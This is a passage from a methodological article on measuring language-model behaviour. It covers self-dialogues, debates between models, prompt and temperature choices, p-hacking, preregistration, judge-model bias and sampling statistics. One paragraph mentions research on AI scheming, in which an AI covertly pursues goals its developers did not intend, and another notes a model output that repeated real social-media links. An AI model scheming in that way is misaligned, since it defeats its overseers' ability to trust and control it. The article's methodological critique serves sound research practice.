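A finished dialogue can also change the answers to questions that follow it. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined all 42 questions of a survey about its view of the world when its own dialogue was still in the prompt, but answered all 42 without it. A researcher could report either result as the model's attitude to such surveys.

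The effect on safety is harder to attribute to the attractor. After a dialogue, several models responded safely to harmful requests more often, and the increase was larger when the dialogue had ended in bliss. But the dialogues that ended in bliss came mostly from different models than the dialogues that didn't. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a dialogue about arithmetic also reduced harmful answers, so the spiritual content may have contributed little.

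### Debates between models

In a more structured kind of conversation, Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate 20 topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, with one assigned to support a position and the other to oppose it. Seven models debated for 20 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 for only 10 because of its cost. They converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the debates ended.

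They conclude that each model's debates end in a region of their own. Part of the evidence is a separation score:

S = (average squared distance between model A's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, B) / (average squared distance of A's endpoints from their centre)

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But this score can never fall below 1. If W is the spread of a model's endpoints around their centre and D is the distance between the two centres, the formula is equivalent to:

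S = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The score therefore does not show that the regions are separate.

Other results give the conclusion some support. Grouping the endpoints by model scored 0.07 on a standard measure of clustering that runs from −1 to 1. That score is weak, but random groupings almost never matched it. The endpoints also resembled each other less than the word "attractor" might suggest. For five of the eight models, the texts for different topics differed more at the last turn than at the first.

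The tone also became more agreeable as the conversations went on. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, rated how far each message agreed with the previous one, from −1 to 1. Across all the conversations, the average rose from 0.28 in the first turns to 0.69 in the last. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite came to exchange compliments and thank each other for an enriching discussion. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often commented on the conversation itself. These habits resemble the early phases of the bliss conversations, even though the prompt supplied a topic and a disagreement.

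A model's final messages also depend on its partner. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The results ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to 1% further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. How a model ends a debate with its own copy therefore does not reliably predict how it will end one with another partner. Ko and Geiping did not test human partners.

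### Prompts with almost nothing in them

A model also reads its own output when it writes a long text from a very short prompt. After a few sentences, nearly all the text it is continuing is its own. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) used this method to look for the topics models write about when the prompt does not name one.

The researchers wrote 36 prompts in six styles, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and strings of punctuation. They gave these to 16 open models from four families without the chat template, the fixed markers that normally show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Each model produced 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Another model labelled the topic of each text.

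| Model family | Notable topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%), philosophy (6.7%) |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%, the highest of the four) |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions |

GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models in the study, also labelled the texts. When Kwon and Zou had two other models relabel about an eighth of them, all three agreed exactly on only 63%, but the main differences between model families remained. Labelling errors can't easily explain differences this large. They probably reflect differences in training, although the study did not examine the training data.

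The topics also depended on the style of the prompt. Mathematics and programming were most common after conversational openings, step-by-step phrases and punctuation, while openings such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology. Kwon and Zou found similar topics in two random halves of the prompts, but both halves had the same mix of styles, so this test could not show how much the overall percentages depend on that mix. A set with more article openings would probably have raised the share of medicine for every model family.

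Top-p truncation could have hidden some topics. After a nearly empty prompt, many first words are plausible, and top-p could remove a topic that usually begins with an uncommon word. Religion made up less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's texts, but its share might be higher under unbiased sampling.

Kwon and Zou interpret the texts as reflecting the probabilities that a model acquired in training, with little influence from a prompt. They caution that the topics of these texts do not reliably show what a model is good at. GPT-OSS rarely wrote about law, for example, but does not necessarily do worse than the others on legal tests. Leaving out the chat template also strongly affects the texts, because most of these models learned to answer users with one in place. When Kwon and Zou put it back, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted.

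The chat template can also make different models look alike. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, as *Artificial Hivemind* had reported. Without it, the answers also included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. So some of the sameness in the earlier study depends on the chat format, though most users encounter that format.

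### Traces of training formats

Kwon and Zou classified 6.8% of the texts as degenerate, meaning that a phrase of at least 10 characters appeared at least five times in a row and the repetition filled at least 5% of the text. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. More than 96% of these repetitions continued until the length limit.

That limit affects the comparison. Repetition began after about 3,000 characters on average in DeepSeek's degenerate texts, but after more than 6,000 in Qwen's and GPT-OSS's. With a much lower limit, many of the later repetitions would not have started, and Qwen might have looked no more repetitive than DeepSeek.

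The repeated phrases often resembled pieces of training data. Empty code blocks accounted for 34% of GPT-OSS's repeated phrases. Polite formulas such as "feel free to" and "let me know" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts, and phrases that announce an exercise's answer, such as "final answer is", appeared in 6.1%.

One DeepSeek text repeated a mathematics question and its solution as a data record with two entries, labelled "human" and "gpt". People use this format to store conversations with ChatGPT. Kwon and Zou point out that the model may have memorised a real training example or invented a plausible one. Either way, the model has probably seen the format in training, but the text alone does not show that ChatGPT wrote the solution.

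Some Llama texts repeated links to social media accounts. Many of the links in the collection were invalid, but one text contained links to Facebook and Instagram accounts that Kwon and Zou could open in January 2026. That text matters for a privacy audit even if such outputs are very rare.

### From the loop to ordinary use

The three studies from 2026 varied different parts of the procedure:

| | Ko and Geiping | Lopez-Sola and colleagues | Kwon and Zou |
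|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | No comparison | Provider defaults only | 1.0 only |
| Repeated runs | Three for selected debates | Five per model | 16,000 texts per model |
| Opening | 20 topics | "Hello!", with arithmetic for one model | 36 short prompts |
| System prompt | Debating or neutral roles | AI agent or philosopher, with two tax roles for one model | None |
| Length | 20 turns | 60 messages | Up to 4,096 tokens |

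None of them shows how the patterns change with temperature. Using provider defaults also makes it harder to compare models, because those defaults can differ. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash may have ended in different patterns partly because they ran at different settings.

Another untested explanation for the bliss pattern is that the dialogues ran for a fixed number of turns. People usually leave after saying goodbye, but these models had to keep producing messages even after they had finished their conversation. Thanks, silence and single words are natural ways to fill the remaining turns. Ending each dialogue at the first farewell would show how much of the pattern had developed before then.

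If a model's conversations with itself end the same way despite varied openings, they provide good evidence of how it responds to its own text under those instructions. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary use, where a person brings a task, replies in their own words and often leaves after a few messages. The evidence is more directly relevant to a company that lets two AI agents exchange messages unsupervised. If the agents spend the last 40 of 60 messages thanking each other, the company pays for those messages even if customers would rarely see one.

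## Selecting prompts, settings and outputs after seeing results

To find out which Italian city a model recommends, a researcher has to choose a prompt wording, a temperature, an order for the options and a way of scoring the answers. There are usually several reasonable choices for each. If she tries ten combinations and reports only one, her report can be accurate and still mislead readers, because they do not see the other nine.

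Statisticians call this selection p-hacking when the aim is a statistically significant result, which usually means one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, whose members reanalysed the same data until significant effects appeared. Journals later retracted 18 of their papers. A researcher using a language model doesn't need to reanalyse old data, because every new prompt produces a new dataset within minutes.

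### How repeated tries produce a finding

Suppose a researcher tests for an effect that does not exist. At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that eleven independent tests produce no false positives is 0.95¹¹, or 57%, so the chance of at least one is 43%. That chance rises to 64% with 20 tests and 92% with 50. She could compensate by using a stricter level of 0.45% (5% divided by 11) for each of the eleven tests, but readers can check this only if she reports how many tests she ran.

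Different configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) of one model are not independent tests, because they share the model's parameters and usually the same texts. A model that misreads sarcasm will probably misread it under most prompts. The researcher therefore has fewer separate chances of a false positive, so the true probability of getting one may be below 43%. But agreement between configurations is also weak confirmation, since they can all share one error.

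The 5% level also assumes that only chance can make the result differ from the truth. Suppose a model picks Florence and Rome equally often on average over many wordings, but one wording raises Florence to 60%. In 100 samples, the model must pick Florence at least 59 times to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, which happens about 62% of the time with this wording. In 1,000 samples, it happens almost every time. Collecting more samples makes the finding look firmer even though it still depends on the wording.

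Thomas and colleagues ran eleven configurations on 20 models, and two of the configurations show how easily a finding can appear or disappear. Both used a plain prompt at temperature 0, but one also set top-p to 0.3. Top-p has no effect under greedy decoding, because the most probable token is always kept, so the two configurations were equivalent if the providers applied the requested temperature. In a task about food diaries, they still fell on opposite sides of the threshold for an effect in 4 of the 18 models with usable results.

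### Tuning, innocent choices and striking examples

Some researchers deliberately rework a prompt until it gives the answer they want. Many more make one reasonable choice and never learn what the alternatives would have shown, or stop adjusting once the results look sensible. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The problem can arise even when a researcher runs a single analysis in good faith, if she would have chosen a different one had the data looked different. Readers usually can't tell deliberate tuning from an innocent choice, because rerunning the reported configuration gives similar results in both cases.

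Prompt choices made in good faith can still have large effects on results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares supposedly equivalent versions of a prompt for labelling texts. Restructuring the clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms changed them by only about 3 points, which could be chance, so someone who tested only synonyms would have concluded that the prompt was robust to rewording.

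*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines models that stand in for human survey respondents and reanalyzes a highly cited 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues. The best configurations reproduced the relationships between people's answers fairly well, but other plausible ones did much worse or gave no usable data. Configurations that matched people on one feature of the data generally did not match them on others, so a good pilot result is not enough to choose a configuration.

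Temperature is another such choice. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models answer the questions from 14 behavioural studies, 1,000 times for each setting. They measured effect sizes the usual way, dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation. If the averages are 4.1 and 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.1, but it rises to 5 if a low temperature shrinks the standard deviation to 0.02. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, 12 effect sizes exceeded 4.0 and the largest was 21.6, whereas none exceeded 2.0 with human participants. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant positive effect into a significant negative one.

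The study's own summary shows how hard this selection is to avoid. It reports that models could predict which studies would replicate, with scores of up to 77% for Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B reached that score at T = 1.0 but scored 36% at T = 0.1, while GPT-4o did best at T = 0.5. Saynova and colleagues print the scores for every temperature, but someone who read only the summary would not see these differences.

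Selective quotation can mislead readers without any statistical analysis. If one output in 200 is startling, 1,000 runs will contain about five, and an article that quotes all five can make them look typical. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this habit with the attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers recorded such feats without asking how often a suitable combination of signs would occur by chance.

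The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. The full record showed that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs. It also contained long, repetitive requests for food, such as an orange, which nobody would have quoted as evidence of grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, relied too heavily on anecdotes. They do not conclude that scheming is impossible or harmless. To judge how common a quoted behaviour is, readers need to know the number of runs and how the quotation was chosen.

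### How often the conclusions are wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They use "LLM hacking" for any case in which the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong scientific conclusion, intentionally or not. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They collected 13 million labels using 18 models, five to seven prompts per task and temperature 0.

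They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and once with each configuration's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed an effect that the human labels did not, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

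With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the hypotheses without an effect appeared to have one. Of the hypotheses with an effect, 32% appeared to have none and 4% appeared to have the opposite effect. The overall risk, which is the average of the error rates for the two kinds of hypothesis, was 31%, and the other large models did about as well. The smallest models had a risk of 50%, barely below the 53% for labels assigned at random.

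Someone who wanted to find or hide an effect could nearly always do so by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. Among the hypotheses with an effect, at least one combination hid the effect for 98.1% and reversed it for 68.3%. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, they could still produce a false effect for 69.7% of hypotheses.

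That last figure also shows that configurations are not independent. These seven models gave false positives about 27% of the time, so with at least 35 combinations of model and prompt per hypothesis, independent errors would have produced at least one false positive for almost every hypothesis. The models must therefore have tended to go wrong on the same hypotheses.

In one task, some configurations scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy but still had a 50% risk of producing a wrong conclusion. A few labelling errors can create a difference between groups if they fall mostly in one group. Wrong conclusions were most frequent when the result was close to the threshold for significance. Some of these are minor, because a change in a p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion even though the evidence has barely changed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer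 ones may have lower error rates.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that use a small number of human labels. Analysing only 100 human labels reduced false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%. Statistical corrections, which use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's errors, could reduce false positives to the intended 5%, but they increased the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing the model that best matched the human labels reduced the risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

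The comparison somewhat favours human labels, because the 100 labels came from the same set that defined the correct answer. New annotators would make mistakes, and the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Even so, the result is a strong argument for checking a model against people before using its labels to test a hypothesis. Baumann and colleagues also recommend fixing all configurations in advance and reporting every result, so that researchers can't select among them.

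### When every prompt gives a wrong answer

Reporting every configuration shows how much the results vary, but it may not show the correct answer. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it or neither. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against. The table shows the models' estimates of this share under four prompts, all with greedy decoding.

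| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Adds language about safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Describes the model as a labelling function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Allows reasoning before the label | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

A researcher using Mistral could report that most of the tweets oppose abortion (53.9%) or that little more than a third do (37.1%). Both figures come from prompts that a careful person might write. The average of Mistral's four estimates is 43%, which is still 24 points too low, because every prompt produced an underestimate.

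Choosing the prompt that gives the right total is also unsafe, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In a hate speech task, Zephyr with a plain prompt estimated that 43.0% of tweets were hateful, exactly matching the human labels, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. If the same error rates applied to one group of users with 80% hateful tweets and another with 10%, the estimates would be about 60% and 28%, shrinking a real difference of 70 points to about 31.

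### Committing to an experiment before the model exists

In ordinary preregistration, a researcher publishes the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting data. This gives little protection when the data come from a model that is already available, because she could have privately tried fifty prompts the day before. Thomas and colleagues propose a way round this problem:

1. Develop the prompts and the analysis on current models.
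2. Preregister everything, including the settings, the rules for invalid answers, the statistical test and a precise description of which future models will qualify.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. Run the preregistered analysis on that model and report the result.

A researcher who registers her study before a model exists cannot tune her prompts to that model. In the period Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model.

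They tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. The reviews predate the public release of capable chat models, so they took the correct share of AI-written reviews to be 0%. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. No one had tried to change these people's diets, so calories should be lower on the second day about half the time.

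The eleven configurations included a plain prompt, prompts that hinted at the desired answer, prompts with worked examples, a temperature of 2 and batches of ten items. Thomas and colleagues counted a false result if at least 3% of the reviews came out as AI-written, or if the second day came out lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also gave a false result on the next model released.

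In the review task, 17 of 23 false results (73.9%) did not recur, and in the diet task, 32 of 44 (72.7%) did not. Thomas and colleagues had tested 14 of the 20 models before they preregistered the study in March 2026. Grok 4.20 was the first qualifying model after preregistration. Six of the seven configurations that had given false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, did not give them on Grok 4.20.

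Only 12% of the usable combinations of model and configuration gave a false result in the review task, and 24% in the diet task. If consecutive models had nothing in common, about 88% and 76% of false results, respectively, would not recur in the next model. The observed percentage for the diet task is close to 76%. In the review task, false results recurred more often than they would between unrelated models, so some of the prompts probably affected consecutive models similarly.

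The diet task's 53% threshold is also very lenient, because a model guessing at random would reach it in about 31% of experiments with 100 pairs. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional test at the 5% level requires 59%. Only two combinations reached 59%, the plain prompt and its near-duplicate with top-p, both on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Most of the false results in this task could therefore be noise. The table shows the result of applying each threshold if a model labelled every pair correctly.

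| True share of pairs with a lower second day | Chance of reaching 53% | Chance of reaching 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no effect) | 31% | 4% |
| 55% | 69% | 24% |
| 60% | 94% | 62% |
| 65% | over 99% | 91% |

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the protocol would detect real effects, which they created by resampling the diaries. When one model detected an effect, the next model detected it about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample of diaries. This suggests that waiting for a new model reduces statistical power only slightly. But they used the 53% threshold, which makes detection easy, and they counted only effects that one model had already detected.

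A determined researcher could register the configuration that gave the strongest false result, or the one that had worked on the most models. With either strategy, at least 60% of false results still failed to recur. She could also register many configurations privately and publish only the one that succeeded, which is a weakness of all preregistration. Waiting for a better model would not be enough to avoid false results, because four of the six models released after the registration gave them with at least one configuration.

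The protocol cannot remove an error that all models share. Kotte's three models all underestimated opposition to abortion under every prompt, and a fourth might well do the same.

A test on the next model also can't settle a claim about one particular model. Suppose a researcher claims that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality, and the next model doesn't show the pattern. The original finding could be false, or the two models could differ. The researcher could instead preregister the analysis and have someone else write new prompts that nobody has yet run on GPT-4o. This offers weaker protection, since outsiders have to trust that no one tried the prompts in private.

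### Readers and judge models that see patterns too easily

Reading outputs involves the same kind of selection as choosing prompts. Suppose a reader would notice any of 200 themes, such as travel or loneliness, and each has a 2% chance of appearing unusually often in a batch of outputs. On average, four themes will stand out, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. A reader who names the themes after seeing the outputs has in effect run 200 tests. This may have happened with some of the themes in the empty-string definitions.

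Having a model read the outputs does not solve this. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models number series and asked them to explain the regularity. On 100 random series, the models gave an acceptable answer, such as saying that the series was random, 26.8% of the time on average. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best with 52%, and Llama 3.3 never gave one. However, the prompt implied that there was a regularity, and asking whether there was one might have produced far fewer invented rules.

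Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, compared nine models with people, using 100 people per task and 100 answers per model at temperature 1. In one task, participants read about two communities of animals. The larger community had done 18 good things and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had done 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were the same. Participants then chose a teammate from one of the communities. A second task had the same design but used good and bad news about two companies. In the third, participants read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge in emails before a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

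| Measure | No pattern | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 31% | 43% |
| Rated the events as connected | 4 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 |

The forced choice partly explains the first result. Preferring the larger community can be reasonable, because there is more evidence about it. A standard Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every rate as equally likely puts the chance of good behaviour at 67.9% for the larger community and 66.7% for the smaller. A model that always picked the option with the higher estimate would never choose the smaller community, even though the two estimates are almost equal.

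This explanation does not account for all the results. When Mai and colleagues gave the larger community a slightly worse record, the four models they retested still chose the smaller one only 22% to 35% of the time. In the third task, which is closer to what a judge model does, the same four models gave low ratings when the evidence contradicted a connection and high ratings when it directly supported one. They overrated the connection mainly when the evidence was ambiguous, as it often is when someone looks for themes in a set of outputs. Asking models to reason step by step reduced the gap between them and people but did not close it.

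Agreement between judge models is not a good safeguard. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) compares how people and two models, Gemma and Qwen, judged whether groups of texts formed a disinformation narrative. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two models scored 0.76 to 0.83 with each other, but their majority vote scored only 0.53 to 0.64 with the human majority. Gemma also answered yes more often than both human annotators in every comparison, by 4 to 28 percentage points. Someone who checked one model only against the other would have overestimated how reliable both were.

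A direct check is to give the judge cases in which the correct answer is no. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026), a report on software that searches for research ideas, describes a test in which researchers paired hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics and counted every "match" as an error. A second model also judged 40 pairs again without seeing the first model's answers. Someone still needs to read some of the pairs in a test like this, because a supposedly unrelated pair can have something in common.

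### Blind coding and categories fixed in advance

In blind coding, a person or model assigns each output to a category without being told which prompt, model or temperature produced it, or what the researcher hopes to find. The researcher removes identifying details from the outputs and shuffles them together with outputs from a control prompt. A second coder categorizes the same outputs independently, and the researcher reports how often the two coders agree.

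Blinding does not help if a researcher invents the categories to fit the outputs she is counting. To prevent this, she can split the outputs at random before reading any of them. Suppose she splits 100 descriptions of Italian cities into two sets of 50 and notices a nostalgic tone in the first set. She writes down what counts as nostalgic, with examples and borderline cases, and does not change the definition afterwards. Blind coders then apply it to the second set and to 50 descriptions of cities elsewhere. If they find nostalgia in 12 of the Italian descriptions and 11 of the others, the nostalgic tone is not specific to the model's writing about Italy.

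The list of categories needs an option for outputs that fit none of them. The judge of the "spiritual bliss" conversations had no such option. Fixed categories can also miss something important that nobody expected. The researcher can still read all the outputs and report what surprised her, as long as she says she noticed it only after reading them and counts it in a new set of outputs before treating it as a finding.

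## Testing whether a pattern belongs to the model

Suppose a researcher asks a model to describe Florence in one sentence. She runs the prompt 20 times with greedy decoding, and all 20 answers mention golden light. She concludes that the model associates Florence with golden light. (This example and its figures are invented.)

The 20 answers establish only the behaviour claim, which is that the model mentions golden light when it gets this prompt at temperature 0. Her conclusion also implies that golden light is probable under the model's own distribution, that it stays probable when she rewords the request, and that it is more probable for Florence than for other towns. She should write these claims down before testing them, along with a rule for what counts as golden light.

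Claims about whether a model can do something at all need fewer checks. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can follow rules of invented languages that go against the usual patterns of text. A few clear successes are evidence that they can, so one temperature, 0.7, and 50 outputs per model and rule were a reasonable choice. The same outputs would be weak evidence of how often the models follow such rules at other settings.

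### Unbiased samples and token probabilities

The researcher next draws 200 samples at T = 1, with top-p, top-k and every other form of truncation switched off. Golden light appears in 68 of them, or 34%. For a share p in n samples, the 95% interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives 27% to 41%, which supports only a weaker version of the distribution claim. Golden light is common in the model's answers to this prompt, but about two thirds of them don't mention it.

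The formula fails when a pattern appears in every sample or in none, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Intervals of this type also failed on small benchmarks in a 2025 study by Bowyer and colleagues, cited in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). For a pattern that never appears, researchers can use the rule of three. If the true share is p, the chance that n samples all miss the pattern is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so larger shares are unlikely. If none of the 200 answers mentions mosquitoes, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1.5%.

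The rule of three applies only to the distribution she sampled from. If she ran the earlier customer-service example a thousand times with truncation and saw no denied requests, the rule would put their share below 0.3%, although the model gave them a probability of 1.9%.

If an answer is a single token, a researcher can read its probability directly and avoid sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the benefit for a benchmark where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Reading the probabilities reduces the variance of the score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. Sampling two answers per question reduces it by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half.

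Golden light is harder to measure this way because it can appear at many points in many different sentences. The chain rule gives the probability of one complete sentence, so she would have to add up the probabilities of thousands of sentences that mention golden light. She could read the probability of "golden" after "Florence glows in", but she still would not know how often the model starts a sentence that way.

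Token probabilities are still useful for finding close decisions in a text. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a browser tool that colours each token by its probability. When two models answered a question about an essay by Italo Calvino, Gemini 2.0 Flash had given the 26th token of its answer a probability of only 12%, while GPT-4o had given its own 26th token 49%. Readers could not have seen this difference in the finished texts.

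Not every provider makes these probabilities available. Berry lists Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onwards, OpenAI's models and some open models on Hugging Face as providing them. Anthropic's models are not on the list, and OpenAI refuses requests for them on its reasoning models. For models with hidden probabilities, sampling is the only option.

Sampling doesn't solve the problem if the provider also fixes the temperature at an undisclosed value. The researcher then can't apply the correction for one-token answers described earlier, so she should limit her claim to how the service behaves.

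### Changing the temperature and truncation

The researcher can measure the effect of the settings by repeating the prompt at several of them. In 200 samples at each setting, golden light appears in 71% of answers at T = 0.5, in 39% at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9, and in 14% at T = 1.5. The share falls as the temperature rises, so greedy decoding had made a moderate tendency appear in every answer. The estimate of 34% is unchanged, but an app running at T = 0.5 would mention golden light about twice as often.

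A sweep can also show whether the service applies the requested temperature. If two one-token answers split 60–40 at T = 1, they should split about 69–31 at T = 0.5. If the split stays at 60–40 over thousands of samples, the service is probably not applying the setting. This test doesn't work when one answer has nearly all the probability, because the split then hardly changes.

Shawn Graham proposed sweeps of this kind in 2024. He had run computer simulations built from archaeological data hundreds of times at each combination of settings to see the range of possible outcomes. He did the same with a language model, asking for haiku about the American politician Bob Dole at different temperatures and top-p values and measuring how similar the poems were. He later reported a fault in the code that generated the variations, so his results are not reliable. Researchers can catch some faults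 by including a setting with a known result, such as a temperature of 0, where nearly all the outputs should be the same.

Some researchers lower the temperature to make their results less noisy. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that low temperature. Suppose that at T = 1, a model's chances of answering each question in a true-or-false test correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Its average score is 67%. At T = 0, it gets every question with a chance above 1/2 right and the rest wrong, so its average score rises to 75%. The variance between questions also grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16, and running the test again can't reduce this variance.

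### Testing more than one prompt

The researcher now writes nine more prompts, such as "Sum up Florence in a sentence", and draws 200 unbiased samples for each. The share of answers that mention golden light ranges from 5% to 41% across the ten prompts and averages 20%. The 34% figure was accurate for her original wording, but 20% is a better estimate for requests of this kind.

The uncertainty of that average has two sources. For P prompts with R samples each:

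variance of the average = σ_b²/P + σ_w²/(P × R)

The between-prompt standard deviation, σ_b, measures how much the true shares differ between prompts. The within-prompt variance, σ_w², measures how much answers to the same prompt vary. Drawing more samples per prompt reduces only the error from within-prompt variance.

The table shows four ways to spend 1,000 samples when the pattern appears half the time on average and σ_b is 0.15.

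| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.151 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

Treating the 1,000 samples as independent gives a standard error of about 0.016 for every row. This is correct only when each sample comes from a different prompt. With a single prompt, the true standard error is more than nine times as large.

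For the Florence example, the standard deviation of the ten observed shares is 12.3 percentage points. Dividing it by √10 gives a standard error of 3.9 points, which already includes both sources of uncertainty. The 95% interval is 11% to 29%. It uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96 because there are only ten prompts. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would have given an interval of 18% to 22%.

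Collecting more data can make such mistakes worse. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) simulated evaluations that use one prompt and one judge model. As the number of test items grew, the usual 95% interval contained the true value less often, because it narrowed around a figure that depended on the choice of prompt and judge. In two applications to real data, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

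Test questions can be related in the same way as answers to one prompt. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of each mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases. But drawing 40 programming tasks from only eight sources barely changed the standard deviation, so researchers have to measure whether the grouping matters.

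### How much the prompt matters

Between-prompt variance depends on what a researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 samples per model for each prompt. The table shows how much of the variance came from each source.

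| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The share of variance in originality that prompts account for also depends on which prompts are in the set. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona, while four made only minor changes, such as adding spelling mistakes. Prompts with only minor changes would probably have accounted for less of the variance. Haase and colleagues also used each provider's default settings, so the differences between models include any effect of different temperatures.

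A study that runs each prompt only once can't separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests models on altered versions of benchmark questions, runs each version once, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper limit.

Prompt wording sometimes has little effect. Messing tested four prompt versions on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. The three variance components that involved the prompt made up 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. This fits the earlier evidence that newer models' benchmark accuracy is less sensitive to wording than older results implied. But it is weak evidence about open-ended descriptions like those of Florence, which have no correct answer to keep them similar.

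### Sample sizes and costs

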